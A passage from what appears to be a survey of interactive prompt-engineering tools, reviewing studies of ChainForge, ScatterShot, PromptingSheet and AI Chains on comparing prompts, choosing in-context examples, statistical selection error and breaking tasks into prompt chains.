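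Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard cases, which narrows the gap between their scores. If these cases account for half of the variance, as in the earlier example, the best of the 20 prompts would score about 79%.

Comparing prompts is still worthwhile when they really do differ. Going back to independent scores on 50 cases, suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts are spread around 70%:

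| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Winner's average test score | Winner's average true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 82% | 70% |
| 2 points | 83% | 71% |
| 5 points | 85% | 76% |

The test scores are nearly the same in all three rows, so the user can't tell from the winning score how much the search improved the prompt. The real gain depends on how different the prompts were. Twenty small edits of one prompt probably resemble the second row, and twenty separate approaches to the task probably resemble the third, although real tasks will vary. A user who fixates on one approach therefore gains less from the search, even with careful testing.

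The remedy is still to retest the winning prompt on cases that played no part in choosing it. The new score is only an estimate. If the prompt's true accuracy is 76%, its score on 100 new cases will usually be within about 8 points of that, and its score on 400 within about 4.

In the workflow that Strobelt and colleagues describe, the user runs the 100-case test, notices that the model confuses two answers, changes the wording and runs the test again. This is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but the second score is partly a result of choosing wording to suit those cases. A user who needs a reliable score has to set aside other cases until the editing is finished. Any of the three tools could support this without much new machinery by holding back part of the user's data and showing the score on it only once.

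### What people did with ChainForge

The arithmetic depends on people using such a tool to compare different prompts on a fair number of cases. Arawjo and colleagues gave 21 people 75 minutes each with ChainForge. Most came from computing, engineering or the natural sciences, and all but one had used a language model before.

The first task was to choose a model for rewriting blunt emails in a professional tone. Participants all saw the same stored responses to four emails, in the same order, and two criteria, which were that the response should contain only the email and that it should sound very professional. Eight participants chose PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. They noticed mostly the same differences between the models but valued them differently. One liked PaLM 2 for its long emails, while another rejected it as too lengthy. Claude 2 tended to put explanations around the email,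 which broke the first criterion, but some participants chose it anyway because they thought the explanations would help users.

Arawjo and colleagues infer that prompt engineering will never be fully automatic. That goes further than the evidence, since they deliberately chose a task with no right answer. When a program needs dates in one fixed format, there is a right answer, and software can search for a prompt that produces it. Still, the split does mean that a tool can't settle a choice between prompts or models just by showing four emails on a screen, because someone first has to decide what matters more.

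Participants then wrote at least two more prompts and compared them. Thirteen of the 21 only varied the prompt they had been given. For a third criterion, conciseness, participants saw a plot of response lengths, which changed some of their minds. One participant had added formatting instructions step by step and found that asking for "an email format" made the replies longer. Another preferred the text from one prompt but saw that a different prompt gave more consistent lengths, and wanted to combine the two.

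In the remaining time, participants investigated a question of their own. A graduate student from Indonesia asked several models, in English and in Indonesian, what share of Indonesian students go to university. The percentages differed between models, and the same model gave different figures in the two languages. Models that cited the World Bank or UNESCO when asked in English cited Indonesia's statistics agency when asked in Indonesian. In a single chat, she would have seen one plausible number and none of these differences. She said afterwards that she had lost trust in AI.

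About half of the participants only explored in this way, sending a few prompts, reading the answers and trying something else. Others went on to build an automatic check, and a few who had brought their own data used one to refine a prompt. Experience didn't guarantee systematic testing. One participant, an expert programmer who had done research on image models, built an elaborate evaluation and then ran only one prompt through it.

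The ChainForge study can show that people can use the tool, what they choose to do with it and where they get stuck. Because it had no comparison condition, it can't show that ChainForge led to better prompts than a chat window would have. Fifteen participants said their understanding of AI had changed, for example, but an hour with several chat windows and a helpful researcher might have had the same effect. We also can't tell from the study whether the limited exploration was due to the tool, the short session or the participants. Arawjo and colleagues say they chose this design because a controlled task would have covered only a small part of a broad tool, and because no existing interface had all the same features to compare it with. They also call for controlled experiments on parts of the tool.

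### Experiments with a baseline

In *ChainBuddy*, Zhang and Arawjo (2024) soon ran such an experiment, with ChainForge as the baseline. They added an assistant that asks the user a few questions and then drafts a comparison in ChainForge. Twelve people, nearly all from computer science or engineering, did one task with the assistant and one without, with up to 12 minutes for each. The researchers told participants that the goal was a setup for comparing prompts, and a tutorial had just shown them a very similar setup.

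Even so, two-thirds of the setups that people built without the assistant failed to compare two prompts. Only one setup built with the assistant failed to. Experts rated the assisted setups clearly higher without knowing which ones they were. Yet participants rated their own success about the same in both conditions, so many had evidently not noticed that their setup didn't compare two prompts. The time limit was tight, the tool was new to most participants, and the experts graded the setups rather than any prompts that came out of them. But the result suggests that a side-by-side display does little to reduce fixation unless something also supplies a second prompt.

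In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) measured whether people's prompts improve. Twenty participants, mostly graduate students who used language models daily, wrote prompts in a spreadsheet for sorting tweets about COVID-19 into five levels of sentiment. In each of at least four rounds, they saw the model's labels for either 10 or 50 tweets, but had no correct answers to check them against. At the end, the participants labelled a set of tweets by hand, and the researchers compared the model's labels with these. Only 9 of the 20 had improved their accuracy, about what chance would produce. Seeing more tweets per round sometimes helped.

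PromptingSheet, the spreadsheet tool in this study, runs one prompt at a time, so the study did not test side-by-side comparison. It does show what happens when users have no reference answers, which a larger grid would not supply. In a pilot with extracts from academic abstracts, one participant agreed with nearly all of the model's labels, perhaps because the material was too specialised to judge. He et al. recommend labelling at least a small set of cases by hand before starting. The same set could be used to choose between prompts, with another kept back for the final test.

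No published experiment seems to compare a side-by-side tool with ordinary chat or code and then score the prompts people end up with. Studies of other prompting aids show how one could work. *Promptile* (2026) tests a tool that lets people reuse pieces of their old prompts. Participants do two matched tasks, one with the tool and one in their own ChatGPT accounts, and the order varies. Researchers studying a comparison tool could also score the resulting prompts blind on fresh cases and check whether any benefit lasts. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) reports that students in a graduate robotics course who used a structured form for writing prompts wrote a larger share of clear requests for code than classmates with the normal ChatGPT interface. The difference disappeared in the next session, when everyone used the normal interface.

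### Learning that no prompt is good enough

Arawjo and colleagues also interviewed eight people who had found ChainForge on their own and used it, or adapted its code, for real work. The sample favours the tool, because people who tried it and gave up were unlikely to volunteer. Five were using it to work out how to process data, which the researchers hadn't expected. These users imported a spreadsheet, ran a prompt on every row, adjusted the prompt and exported the results. If the prompt is only needed for that spreadsheet, the selection error matters much less, because there are no new cases for the prompt to fail on.

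Two of the eight concluded that the models weren't good enough for their tasks. One wanted to clean a column of data and decided that language models were too unreliable for it. The other was extracting details from podcast descriptions, and when neither of the OpenAI models he tried was good enough, he started looking at models he could run himself. Those were models from 2023, and current ones might well manage both tasks. But negative results like these are valuable, and someone trying a few prompts in a chat window could easily miss them, since most prompts work some of the time. They are also more trustworthy than positive results. Luck inflates the score of the best prompt in a comparison, so if even that score is too low, the true accuracy of the prompts tried is probably lower still.

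## In-context examples and the tools for choosing them

Some rules are easier to show than to state. A user who can't describe the tone of a good reply can still paste in three good replies. But any set of examples fits more than one rule, and the model may follow one the user didn't intend. In the holiday prompt, for instance, the two examples left the date format open. *ScatterShot* and similar tools help users find examples that rule out the wrong readings. Whether the search is worth the effort depends on how much recent models gain from examples.

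### What an example conveys

Suppose a company wants a model to sort customers' emails and gives it these examples:

> I was charged twice => BILLING; The app crashes on launch => TECHNICAL; My invoice is wrong => BILLING

The examples show a format (one word in capitals after an arrow), a range of labels (there seem to be two), a kind of input (short complaints) and a rule (complaints about money get one label and complaints about faults get the other). They don't show what to do with an email asking for a job, and the model will probably output one of the two labels anyway. For such cases, Wu and colleagues suggest adding a negative example, which pairs an input that doesn't fit the task with the output "N/A". Without one, a model that converts holidays to dates may well produce a date for "yesterday".

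Early experiments suggested that the rule was the least important of these. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found that models didn't always need correct labels in their examples, as Wang and Jia (2026) recount in *Meta-Sel*. The format and the choice of examples could still make a large difference. But in a 2023 experiment that changed the labels systematically, larger models could learn the new rule from the examples, according to *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). A mislabelled example is therefore probably a bigger risk with a model that is good at learning from examples.

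Format alone can account for a large apparent gain from examples. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a small Gemma 4 model scored 67.7% on 200 competition maths problems when told to solve them step by step, and 77.9% when the prompt also included three worked solutions. But the scorer looked for the final answer inside a special marker, which Gemma often left out. When another model extracted the answers from Gemma's failed responses, the score without examples rose to about 91%. Much of the ten-point gain may therefore have come from showing Gemma where to put the answer. The researchers didn't rescore the version with examples, so the exact share is unknown.

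### Order and number

According to *Order Matters* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering the examples in a prompt could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Lu and colleagues published a similar finding in 2022. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, so testing them all is impractical. *Order Matters* concludes that order still has a significant effect and that it is hard to find one order that works well for every input.

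A common suggestion is to put the most relevant example last, on the theory that models give more weight to what comes last in the prompt. *SMMILE* (2025) reports this recency bias in models that answer medical questions about images. The test used only 69 problems, and not all later results from text models match.

Adding a few examples usually improves classification, but the gain varies widely. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared four examples with none. When the small model Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, the examples raised its score by 10.3 points on detecting sarcasm and 7.8 points on sorting news stories, but lowered it by about 4% of its original value on sorting questions by type. Larger models gained less. This makes sense if examples mainly show where people draw the line between categories that blur together, such as sarcasm and sincerity, and if larger models can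 already draw that line fairly well.

### When hundreds of examples fit

Early models could take only a few dozen examples, so the choice mattered a great deal. With enough labelled data, software can make the choice separately for each input by searching for the most similar cases. Wang and Jia offer a simple account of why this works for classification. Suppose each chosen example i has a probability pᵢ of sharing the new input's correct label, and the model succeeds whenever at least one of them does. If the examples are independent, then

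P(correct) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If three examples each have an independent 50% chance of matching, the chance that at least one matches is 87.5%. This calculation is deliberately simplified, but it helps explain why similarity can be overdone and a good set needs some variety. If the three examples are near-copies of one another, they all match or all fail to match, and the chance of success falls back to 50%.

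Wang and Jia compared 12 methods on four sets of user requests, with five open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. Careful selection of examples helped the smaller models most, but it could harm the larger ones when there were many fine-grained labels.

A long context window can hold hundreds or thousands of examples, which might make selection unnecessary. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 200 examples on four tasks. As the number grew, randomly chosen examples worked almost as well as examples similar to the input on three of the tasks. On the fourth, sorting questions into 50 types, similar examples still worked better at 200. The gap narrows because a similarity search adds the most similar examples first, and by the hundredth it is adding cases that have little to do with the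 input.

Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Refract ICL*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that careful selection matters even with thousands of examples. They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their simplest search counts the words that an example shares with the input and gives rare words more weight. This table shows the gains over a prompt with no examples, in points on a 100-point scale:

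| Task | 1 random | 1 similar | 100 random | 100 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating documentation into Japanese | 15 | 25 | 26 | 38 |
| Spotting counterfactual statements | 12 | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Marking details in flight requests | 67 | 74 | 76 | 80 |

The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. On counterfactuals, the advantage of similar examples shrinks from 15 points to 2 as the number of examples grows, much as Golchin and colleagues found. In translation it doesn't shrink, and a single similar example does almost as well as 100 random ones. Documentation repeats many phrases, so a similar sentence may contain part of the translation. A random sample is enough to show where the boundary between two classes lies, but it will rarely contain the phrase a translator needs. Adding more random examples, up to 2,000, didn't improve results on every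 task.

Choosing new examples for every input also increases computation, because a provider can store and reuse its processing of a block of examples only if the block stays fixed. Golchin and colleagues therefore combined 20 examples similar to the input with a fixed block of others. In the attention step, where the model relates tokens to one another, computation grows roughly with N² for a prompt of N tokens. If c tokens are stored and f are new, it is about c × f + f². Suppose that the prompt has 200 examples, and that each example and the input have 100 tokens. Replacing all the examples every time takes 20,100², or about 404 million units of computation. Keeping 180 of them fixed takes 18,000 × 2,100 + 2,100², or about 42 million. This agrees with the tenfold saving the researchers report. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of similarity search alone.

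Golchin and colleagues put the randomly chosen examples in random order and did not test other orders, because earlier work had found that order has a negligible effect when there are many examples. The Gemini models in both studies are several generations old, and newer models may need fewer examples for the same result. But general ability alone does not let a model predict which of several acceptable translations a company prefers.

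### Correct examples that lower accuracy

It is natural to assume that a correct example can at worst be useless. Qiu and colleagues separate whether an example is correct from whether it helps. They define the usefulness of example i as

usefulness of i = (error rate without i) − (error rate with i)

A negative value means the example does harm. The value depends on the model, the other examples and the inputs, so nobody can determine it from the example alone.

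In their main test, models had to say whether a sentence was positive or negative, with 32 examples in the prompt. The researchers edited the examples to reverse their meaning and corrected the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, and becomes negative with "can't" in place of "can". Every example was still correct, and the prompt repeated the instruction to do sentiment analysis. The test sentences were unedited. Some of the accuracies, in percent:

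| Model | No examples | 32 ordinary examples | 32 edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The edited examples fit the right rule, but many also fit a wrong one, which is to give the opposite of what the adjective suggests. Small models appear to apply something like this wrong rule to ordinary sentences. Disruption to the prompt alone doesn't explain the drop in score, because Llama 3.1 8B still scored 95.1% when the researchers replaced all the example sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east".

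The harm came mostly from extreme sets. With half of the examples edited, both small Llama models still scored at least 95%. Few people would write 32 negated sentences by accident, but someone who takes all their examples from one week's complaints could create a similar imbalance. The task was also so easy that most models were nearly perfect without examples, so adding examples could barely raise their scores but could lower them a lot.

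The effects were smaller on harder material. Qiu and colleagues gave models logic puzzles with eight worked examples, then added irrelevant facts to the examples and shuffled the premises. On the hardest puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Qwen3.5 27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. The ordinary examples didn't always help the newer models. They raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 5 points but lowered those of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B by 1 to 2 points, which may be noise.

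The same study tested position by editing 28 of the 32 sentiment examples and changing where they appeared in the prompt. Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% with the edited examples nearest the question and 70.1% with them at the start, which fits a recency bias. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with them nearest the question (92.8%) than at the start (85.2%), as did Qwen2.5 3B. Qiu and colleagues conclude that smaller models are strongly sensitive to recent examples, but only one of these three small models supports that. Putting the best example last is therefore not a safe general rule.

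### Worked solutions and models that reason

For models trained to reason at length before answering, a worked solution in the prompt can conflict with the model's own approach. OpenAI and DeepSeek have each advised against standard worked-reasoning prompts for such models or avoided them in their own tests. One possible explanation is that the usual examples, written for earlier models, were worse than what the newer models could produce themselves.

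In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this with better examples. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model at the time. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. All five did worse with the examples. On AIME 2025, a competition maths test, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

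Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In the first, the model treats two similar questions as the same. One example arranged the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers and used sums of about 18. On a divisibility question with the same digits, the model reused the 18 and ignored part of the divisibility rule. In the second, the model fails to transfer a useful method from an example. In one example, certain adjacent pairs were not allowed, and the solution listed them all. The new question was about people choosing chairs, with no three occupied chairs allowed in a row. Listing the adjacent chairs would have helped, but the model instead ruled out any two occupied chairs next to each other.

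As a remedy, the researchers have the model compare the two questions, write down which methods carry over, and then solve the new question without seeing the example. With this procedure, GPT-4.1's score on AIME rose from 34% to 48%. Part of that gain may come from the extra steps, since the baseline was answering directly. Still, it suggests that worked solutions contain useful information that models often fail to extract just by reading them.

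The largest drop in these studies comes from Zhang and colleagues, in November 2026. They tested Ministral 3 8B, a small open model from the French company Mistral, on the same 200 maths problems that they had given Gemma:

| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| Three at random | 3,859 | 68.1% |
| Three retrieved for similarity | 11,112 | 26.5% |
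| One retrieved for similarity | 3,807 | 68.5% |

With three retrieved examples, 64.3% of Ministral's answers matched the answer to one of the examples, apparently because it was solving the wrong problem. The figure was about 15% in the other two conditions with examples. Some of those matches may be coincidences, since many maths answers are small whole numbers.

The retrieved examples differed from the random ones in more than similarity, so this result does not show that similarity search is harmful. They came from a different pool, made up of problems that the model had sometimes got wrong, and their solutions were about three times as long. Cutting the retrieved examples from three to one restored accuracy to the level of the random set, so similarity itself may have done no harm. But the cut changed both the number of examples and the length of the prompt, so either could explain the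 recovery. Even then, a prompt with no examples scored 19 points higher than one with a single retrieved example.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues better isolates the effect of prompt length. For each problem, they wrote a close paraphrase with the same method of solution and used it as an ideal example. This raised accuracy well above that of a prompt with no examples. As they added more copies of the same example, accuracy rose a little at first but eventually fell below the level without examples, even though all the added text was relevant.

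Even with ordinary prompts, examples did not reliably help. Across five kinds of task and three small models, three random examples produced a higher average score than a simple prompt in 7 of 15 cases and a lower one in 8. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The results also vary by model. When the task was to find a name in a long list, examples raised Qwen3 8B's score from 31% to 46% but lowered Ministral's from 62% to 50%.

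*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) is more favourable to examples. It reports that reasoning models do better than other models of similar size when given many examples with worked reasoning. They might have done better without examples too, but the result counts against a general rule that reasoning models can't use them. All the models that Zhang and colleagues tested with examples have about 8 billion parameters, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models are much harder to mislead. It makes sense for a user to test the prompt without examples first, then add a few short ones and keep them only if they help on new inputs.

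### How ScatterShot finds examples

Similarity search needs a large stock of labelled cases, but most people start with unlabelled data and perhaps three examples that came to mind, and labelling more takes time. *ScatterShot* (2023) addresses this by choosing which inputs the user should look at next. One of its test tasks is to find the dates mentioned in a sentence and write them in a standard form.

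ScatterShot needs to group inputs by what matters to the task, but ordinary similarity measures tend to group them by topic. One measure rated "Took a photo today" as closer to "Saw a photo on Flickr" (0.56) than to "Are you going to yoga class today?" (0.30), although only the yoga question also contains a date. ScatterShot therefore finds key phrases by comparing the inputs of the existing examples with their outputs. If most of the text changes, the key phrase is the part that stays the same, in this case "today". If most of the text stays the same, the key phrase is the part that changes. ScatterShot then generalises each phrase into patterns, such as any noun or any date, and looks for them in the unlabelled data.

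Next, ScatterShot groups the inputs into 20 clusters with similar key phrases, such as holidays, exact dates, or words like "yesterday". It puts any cluster with fewer than 10 inputs into one leftover group. The tool repeats the grouping in every round. With only three examples, the clusters are crude because the tool has few key phrases to use, but they improve as the user adds examples.

*Choice of cluster.* The tool ranks the clusters by a score that its designers call the reward:

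reward = (1 − k/m) × ln n + √(ln i / m)

Here n is the number of inputs in the cluster, m is how many of those already have a judged answer, k is how many of the m the current prompt gets right, i is the current round number, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first part is the cluster's error rate multiplied by a measure of its size. The second part is larger for clusters the tool has rarely sampled.

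In an invented example from round 5, a large cluster has n = 449, m = 10 and k = 6, so its reward is 0.4 × 6.11 + √(1.61/10) = 2.84. A small cluster has n = 19, m = 2 and k = 0, so its reward is 1 × 2.94 + √(1.61/2) = 3.84. The small cluster comes first because the model has failed on it every time. Size still counts, but the logarithm limits its influence. If the model had got only 2 of the 10 right in the large cluster, that cluster's reward would be 5.29 and it would come first.

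*Suggested labels.* ScatterShot takes one input from each of the top clusters until it has five. It runs the current prompt on them and shows the user the results, with additions in green and deletions in red.

The user corrects any mistakes and decides whether to add each case to the prompt as an ordinary example, add it as a negative example, or leave it out. The tool counts any output the user leaves unchanged as correct, including mistakes the user misses. In pilot tests, people corrected about 87% of the model's mistakes.

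Once the model has been right on at least 70% of cases in two consecutive rounds, ScatterShot stops showing the user every output. It puts the current examples in three random orders and runs the model on a new input with each ordering. If all three outputs are the same, the tool counts the answer as correct and doesn't show it. If they differ, it shows the user the output to which the model gave the highest probability. The tool thus uses sensitivity to example order, which was a problem for early users of GPT-3, to spot doubtful answers.

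The key-phrase step doesn't suit translation or summarising, where the input and output share too little text for the comparison to find useful phrases. The reward also doesn't account for clusters that are too hard for the model. The error rate on such a cluster stays at 100%, so the tool keeps returning to it. Wu and colleagues warn that this could fill the prompt with unusual cases and make the prompt work less well on ordinary ones.

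### Separating the search from the interface

Wu and colleagues first tested the search with a program in place of the user. The program added the correct answer to the prompt whenever GPT-3 made a mistake. Each run began with three random examples and ended after at most about 40 examples or 100 inspected inputs. The comparison runs were the same but drew inputs at random, so any difference comes from how the tool chooses inputs.

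Averaged over ten runs, the search improved the conversion of dates to the standard form from 66.8 to 70.9 on a 100-point scale. Finding the dates improved from 73.2 to 75.0, too small a gain to rule out chance. The second task was to rewrite a question and its answer as an equivalent yes-or-no pair, so "What room is this? Bathroom" becomes "Is this a bathroom? Yes". On this task, ScatterShot beat random choice by 3.7 points on one measure of overlap with reference answers and 5.7 on another. Wu and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 4 to 5 points. With up to 40 examples, the tool's prompts also scored above a hand-written program of more than 1,000 lines. In the three runs the researchers followed closely, the biggest gains came early, when random choice was most likely to have missed a whole pattern.

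They then asked ten computer science graduate students to do the rewriting task in three steps. Everyone began by choosing and writing examples by hand. One group then used the ScatterShot interface with random inputs, followed by the full tool. The other group used the full tool second and random inputs third. Participants carried their examples over from each step to the next. The researchers then tested the prompts on 100 new cases and scored how closely the word sequences in the outputs matched the reference answers:

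| Order of steps | By hand | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, random, full tool | 63.9 | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| By hand, full tool, random | 65.3 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

Both groups gained about 9 or 10 points in the second step. People with the full tool gained no more than the others, so the search can't explain the improvement. The most obvious possible causes are the interface, which supplies inputs and draft answers, and the extra examples that people had added by then. The study can't separate their effects because nobody spent the second step writing more examples by hand.

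The argument for the search depends on the third step. People who moved from random inputs to the full tool gained about 3 points, and those who moved the other way lost 0.6. This agrees with the simulations, but it is weak evidence by itself because there were ten participants in two groups. People also added more examples with the full tool. They put 81% of the cases the full tool showed them into their prompts, compared with 48% of the random ones, so it saved them from reading many cases they had no use for.

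With random inputs, one participant went through several rounds of similar cases and thought the prompt was doing well. Another said that random sampling "created a false impression of convergence". The full tool looks for mistakes, so its batches make a prompt seem worse than it is, and one participant described "an endless blackhole of errors". Neither kind of batch gives a good estimate of accuracy. Random inputs come closer, but five at a time is far too few, and the agreement test removes many of the cases that are easy for the model. To measure accuracy, a user still needs a separate random sample with correct answers.

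### Answers that are stable and wrong

The agreement test catches an error only if the model's answer changes when the examples are reordered. A model that lacks necessary information may well make the same mistake in every order. In one case from the ScatterShot paper, a sentence mentions Thanksgiving in the past tense, meaning the previous year's holiday, and GPT-3 gave the wrong year. If it had done so under all three orderings, the tool would have counted the answer as correct and hidden it from the user.

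Suppose a prompt gets 80 of 100 inputs right whatever the order of its examples, gets 8 wrong in the same way in every order, and gives different answers to the other 12 depending on the order. ScatterShot shows the user those 12 and counts the other 88 as correct, so the user never sees the 8 consistent errors.

The hidden errors also affect which clusters the tool prioritizes next. In the earlier example of the small cluster with n = 19, the model had failed on both of the inputs tried. If it then gives five more answers that are wrong but stable, the tool counts them as correct, so m = 7 and k = 5, and the cluster's reward by round 10 is 1.41. The reward would be 3.52 if the tool had recorded those answers as wrong. A cluster full of consistent mistakes therefore ranks lower and appears to be solved.

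Wu and colleagues did not report how often answers that passed the agreement test were wrong. The problem could be worse with newer models if their answers change less with the order of the examples, because more answers would then pass, including more wrong ones. Showing the user a random sample of the answers that passed would be a simple safeguard. In the example above, checking 20 of the 88 would give a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one of the 8 errors. Checking the answers with a different model might also help, although two models can make the same mistake.

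### Newer tools

Later interactive tools tend to make examples one part of a larger specification. In PromptingSheet, the spreadsheet tool for labelling tweets, the prompt has separate sheets for background, rules and examples. Users who disagree with one of the model's labels can enter their own and tick a box marked "Gold Shot" if the case would make a good example. He and colleagues leave the choice of examples entirely to the user, so the tool does not help find patterns that people overlook.

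*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) presents a system in which users label borderline cases, for instance in content moderation, and use them to refine both the prompt and a growing test set. One participant said that collecting ambiguous cases had led them "to consider more detailed criteria". Such cases can help users clarify their rules, which is a different benefit from teaching the model. For example, a moderator deciding whether a sarcastic insult is allowed may find that the rules don't cover it, and can then add a sentence to the prompt. Test cases also can't distract the model, because they never enter the prompt. As with PromptIDE's 100-case test, though, users need other cases for a final score.

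Automatic methods are moving towards choosing examples separately for each input, without a user. *You Only Edit Once* (2026) trains a model to look at the examples already selected for a question and either keep them all, delete one, or replace the weakest with a better candidate. The option to delete is useful because an unnecessary example often does harm. Like similarity search, the method needs labelled examples, so it doesn't help someone who is still deciding what the labels should be.

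No published study seems to have tested an interactive tool for choosing examples on current models. ScatterShot's results all come from GPT-3, which often needed examples to identify the task at all. A new study would also have to test people who spend the same amount of time writing clear instructions and use no examples, a condition that was hardly worth including in 2023. If the instructions worked as well as chosen examples, a search like ScatterShot's might still help people find the cases that the instructions need to cover.

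## Breaking a task into a chain of prompts

Comparing prompts and choosing examples both aim to improve a single request to the model. But a model that handles each part of a task well on its own may do badly when it has to handle them all in one request. A chain gives each part its own model call and lets the user edit one call's output before it goes to the next.

### Three steps for one peer review

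In the main example of *AI Chains*, a reviewer has written rough notes on a presentation by someone called Alex. His slides have too much text, his talk has no clear structure, and he doesn't engage his audience. The task is to turn the notes into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each problem. When Wu, Terry and Cai described the whole task in one prompt, the model wrote an impersonal paragraph that didn't give concrete suggestions for all three problems. Their chain has three steps:

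1. **Split.** List the separate problems in the notes.
2. **Suggest.** For each problem, list some remedies, such as using more graphics.
3. **Compose.** Write one friendly paragraph that covers all the problems and remedies.

The same model does every step. The second step is three separate calls, one per problem, so the remedies for crowded slides can't influence the remedies for poor structure. Separating them mattered because models of that period tended to repeat themselves in long outputs.

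Wu, Terry and Cai looked through 73 published demonstrations of language models for operations that a single call could handle reliably. They settled on eight, though they don't claim that the list is complete:

| Purpose | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check the input | Classification | Decide whether a question has an answer |
| Get new content | Factual query | Give the population of a US state |
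| | Generation | Write a two-sentence horror story |
| | Ideation | List remedies for a problem |
| Reorganise content | Information extraction | Find the airport codes in a travel request |
| | Rewriting | Change first person to third person |
| | Splitting | Turn a paragraph into a list of points |
| | Composing | Turn a list of points into a paragraph |

Users can intervene at three levels. They can edit the prompt of one step, for instance to ask for shorter suggestions. They can edit the intermediate text, by deleting a weak suggestion or adding one of their own, and every later step that depends on that text will use the new version. They can also change the structure by adding, removing or reconnecting steps. Someone working with a single prompt can't edit intermediate text, because the model never produces a separate list of suggestions.

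### The experiment with LaMDA

Wu, Terry and Cai tested the tool with 20 employees of a large software company, half of whom had never written a prompt. Each participant did one task twice, once with the chain and once with a plain text box and a run button, in an order that varied between participants. Half wrote the review of Alex's presentation, and the others made English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Participants had up to 25 minutes with each interface. Both interfaces used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters that was roughly comparable to GPT-3.

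| | Text box | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for control (out of 7) | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Rating for help in thinking the task through | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Rating for how well the result matched the goal | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Reruns with nothing changed | 51% | 36% |
| Edits that refined the model's text instead of discarding or replacing it | 41% | 77% |
| Average time (minutes) | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The difference in time was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of two minutes.

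In the blind comparison of the finished work, one rater preferred the chained result for 17 of the 20 participants and the other for 16. If the interfaces were equally good, splits at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% and 1.2% of the time, respectively. The raters judged the same 20 pairs, so their verdicts are not independent, but the result is still fairly convincing for these two tasks.

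The higher control ratings seem to have come from how the chain changed the way people worked. In the text box, people often reran the same prompt, hoping for something better, while the chain let them fix one part and keep the rest. One participant said that progress in the middle of the chain "doesn't get lost". Four of the flashcard makers raised the temperature for brainstorming and lowered it for translation, which nobody did in the text box. The chain also kept people on task, whereas five of the 20 wandered off task in the text box, including one who saw the practice sentence "That man is suspicious to me" and started having the model write a story about him.

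### What produced the improvement?

The researchers supplied chains they had designed for these two tasks, so participants with a chain received a good plan, separate model calls and a better interface together. Any of these could have improved the results.

The plan probably mattered for the flashcards. The chain began by listing situations that a traveller might meet, which made the cards more varied. In the text box, four of the ten flashcard makers used the model only to translate sentences they had written themselves, although the researchers had given them a default prompt that generated English sentences. The plan can't explain as much of the difference on the review task, because nine of the ten participants worked in two stages in the text box, first getting suggestions and then merging them. One tried to rebuild the entire chain there, but kept all the steps in one growing prompt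 instead of separating them, and became "very nervous to edit anything".

A small case study in the same paper tests splitting with no participant involved. The model had to find and fix design mistakes in the code for five charts. A chain first described the code in plain English, then checked the description against design rules, and finally rewrote the code. It identified the broken rule in all five cases and gave a useful fix in two. The researchers also tried several single prompts, and none explained more than one mistake correctly. Five cases judged by one researcher are weak evidence, but they suggest that splitting by itself helped a model of that generation.

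Two more conditions in the main study would have separated the causes better. One group could have used the text box with written instructions for the same steps. The researchers could also have run the chain automatically, with nobody editing, and included its results in the blind comparison. If the raters had liked those results just as much, the participants' edits would have added little to quality, however much control people felt they had.

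Participants also reported drawbacks. Nine said the chains were more complex and harder to learn, and four were unsure how their changes would affect the final result. Three preferred the text box for trying things out freely, and one suggested exploring there first and moving to a chain once the goal was clear. Some of these difficulties may come from having to follow someone else's plan. When the researchers invited changes to the chains at the end, 15 of the 20 participants suggested at least one, and 11 got one working.

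### Building and testing one's own chain

*PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) lets users build their own chains by drawing a box for each step and connecting the boxes with lines. Some boxes call the model. Others run a short program, contact an outside service such as YouTube, or pause so that a person can edit the text.

The programs are necessary because a model's output has no fixed form. If the user rewords one prompt and the model starts returning a numbered list instead of short phrases, the next step, which was written for short phrases, may fail even though nobody changed it. PromptChainer includes ready-made boxes for common conversions, such as splitting a numbered list into items, and example chains whose outputs fit those boxes.

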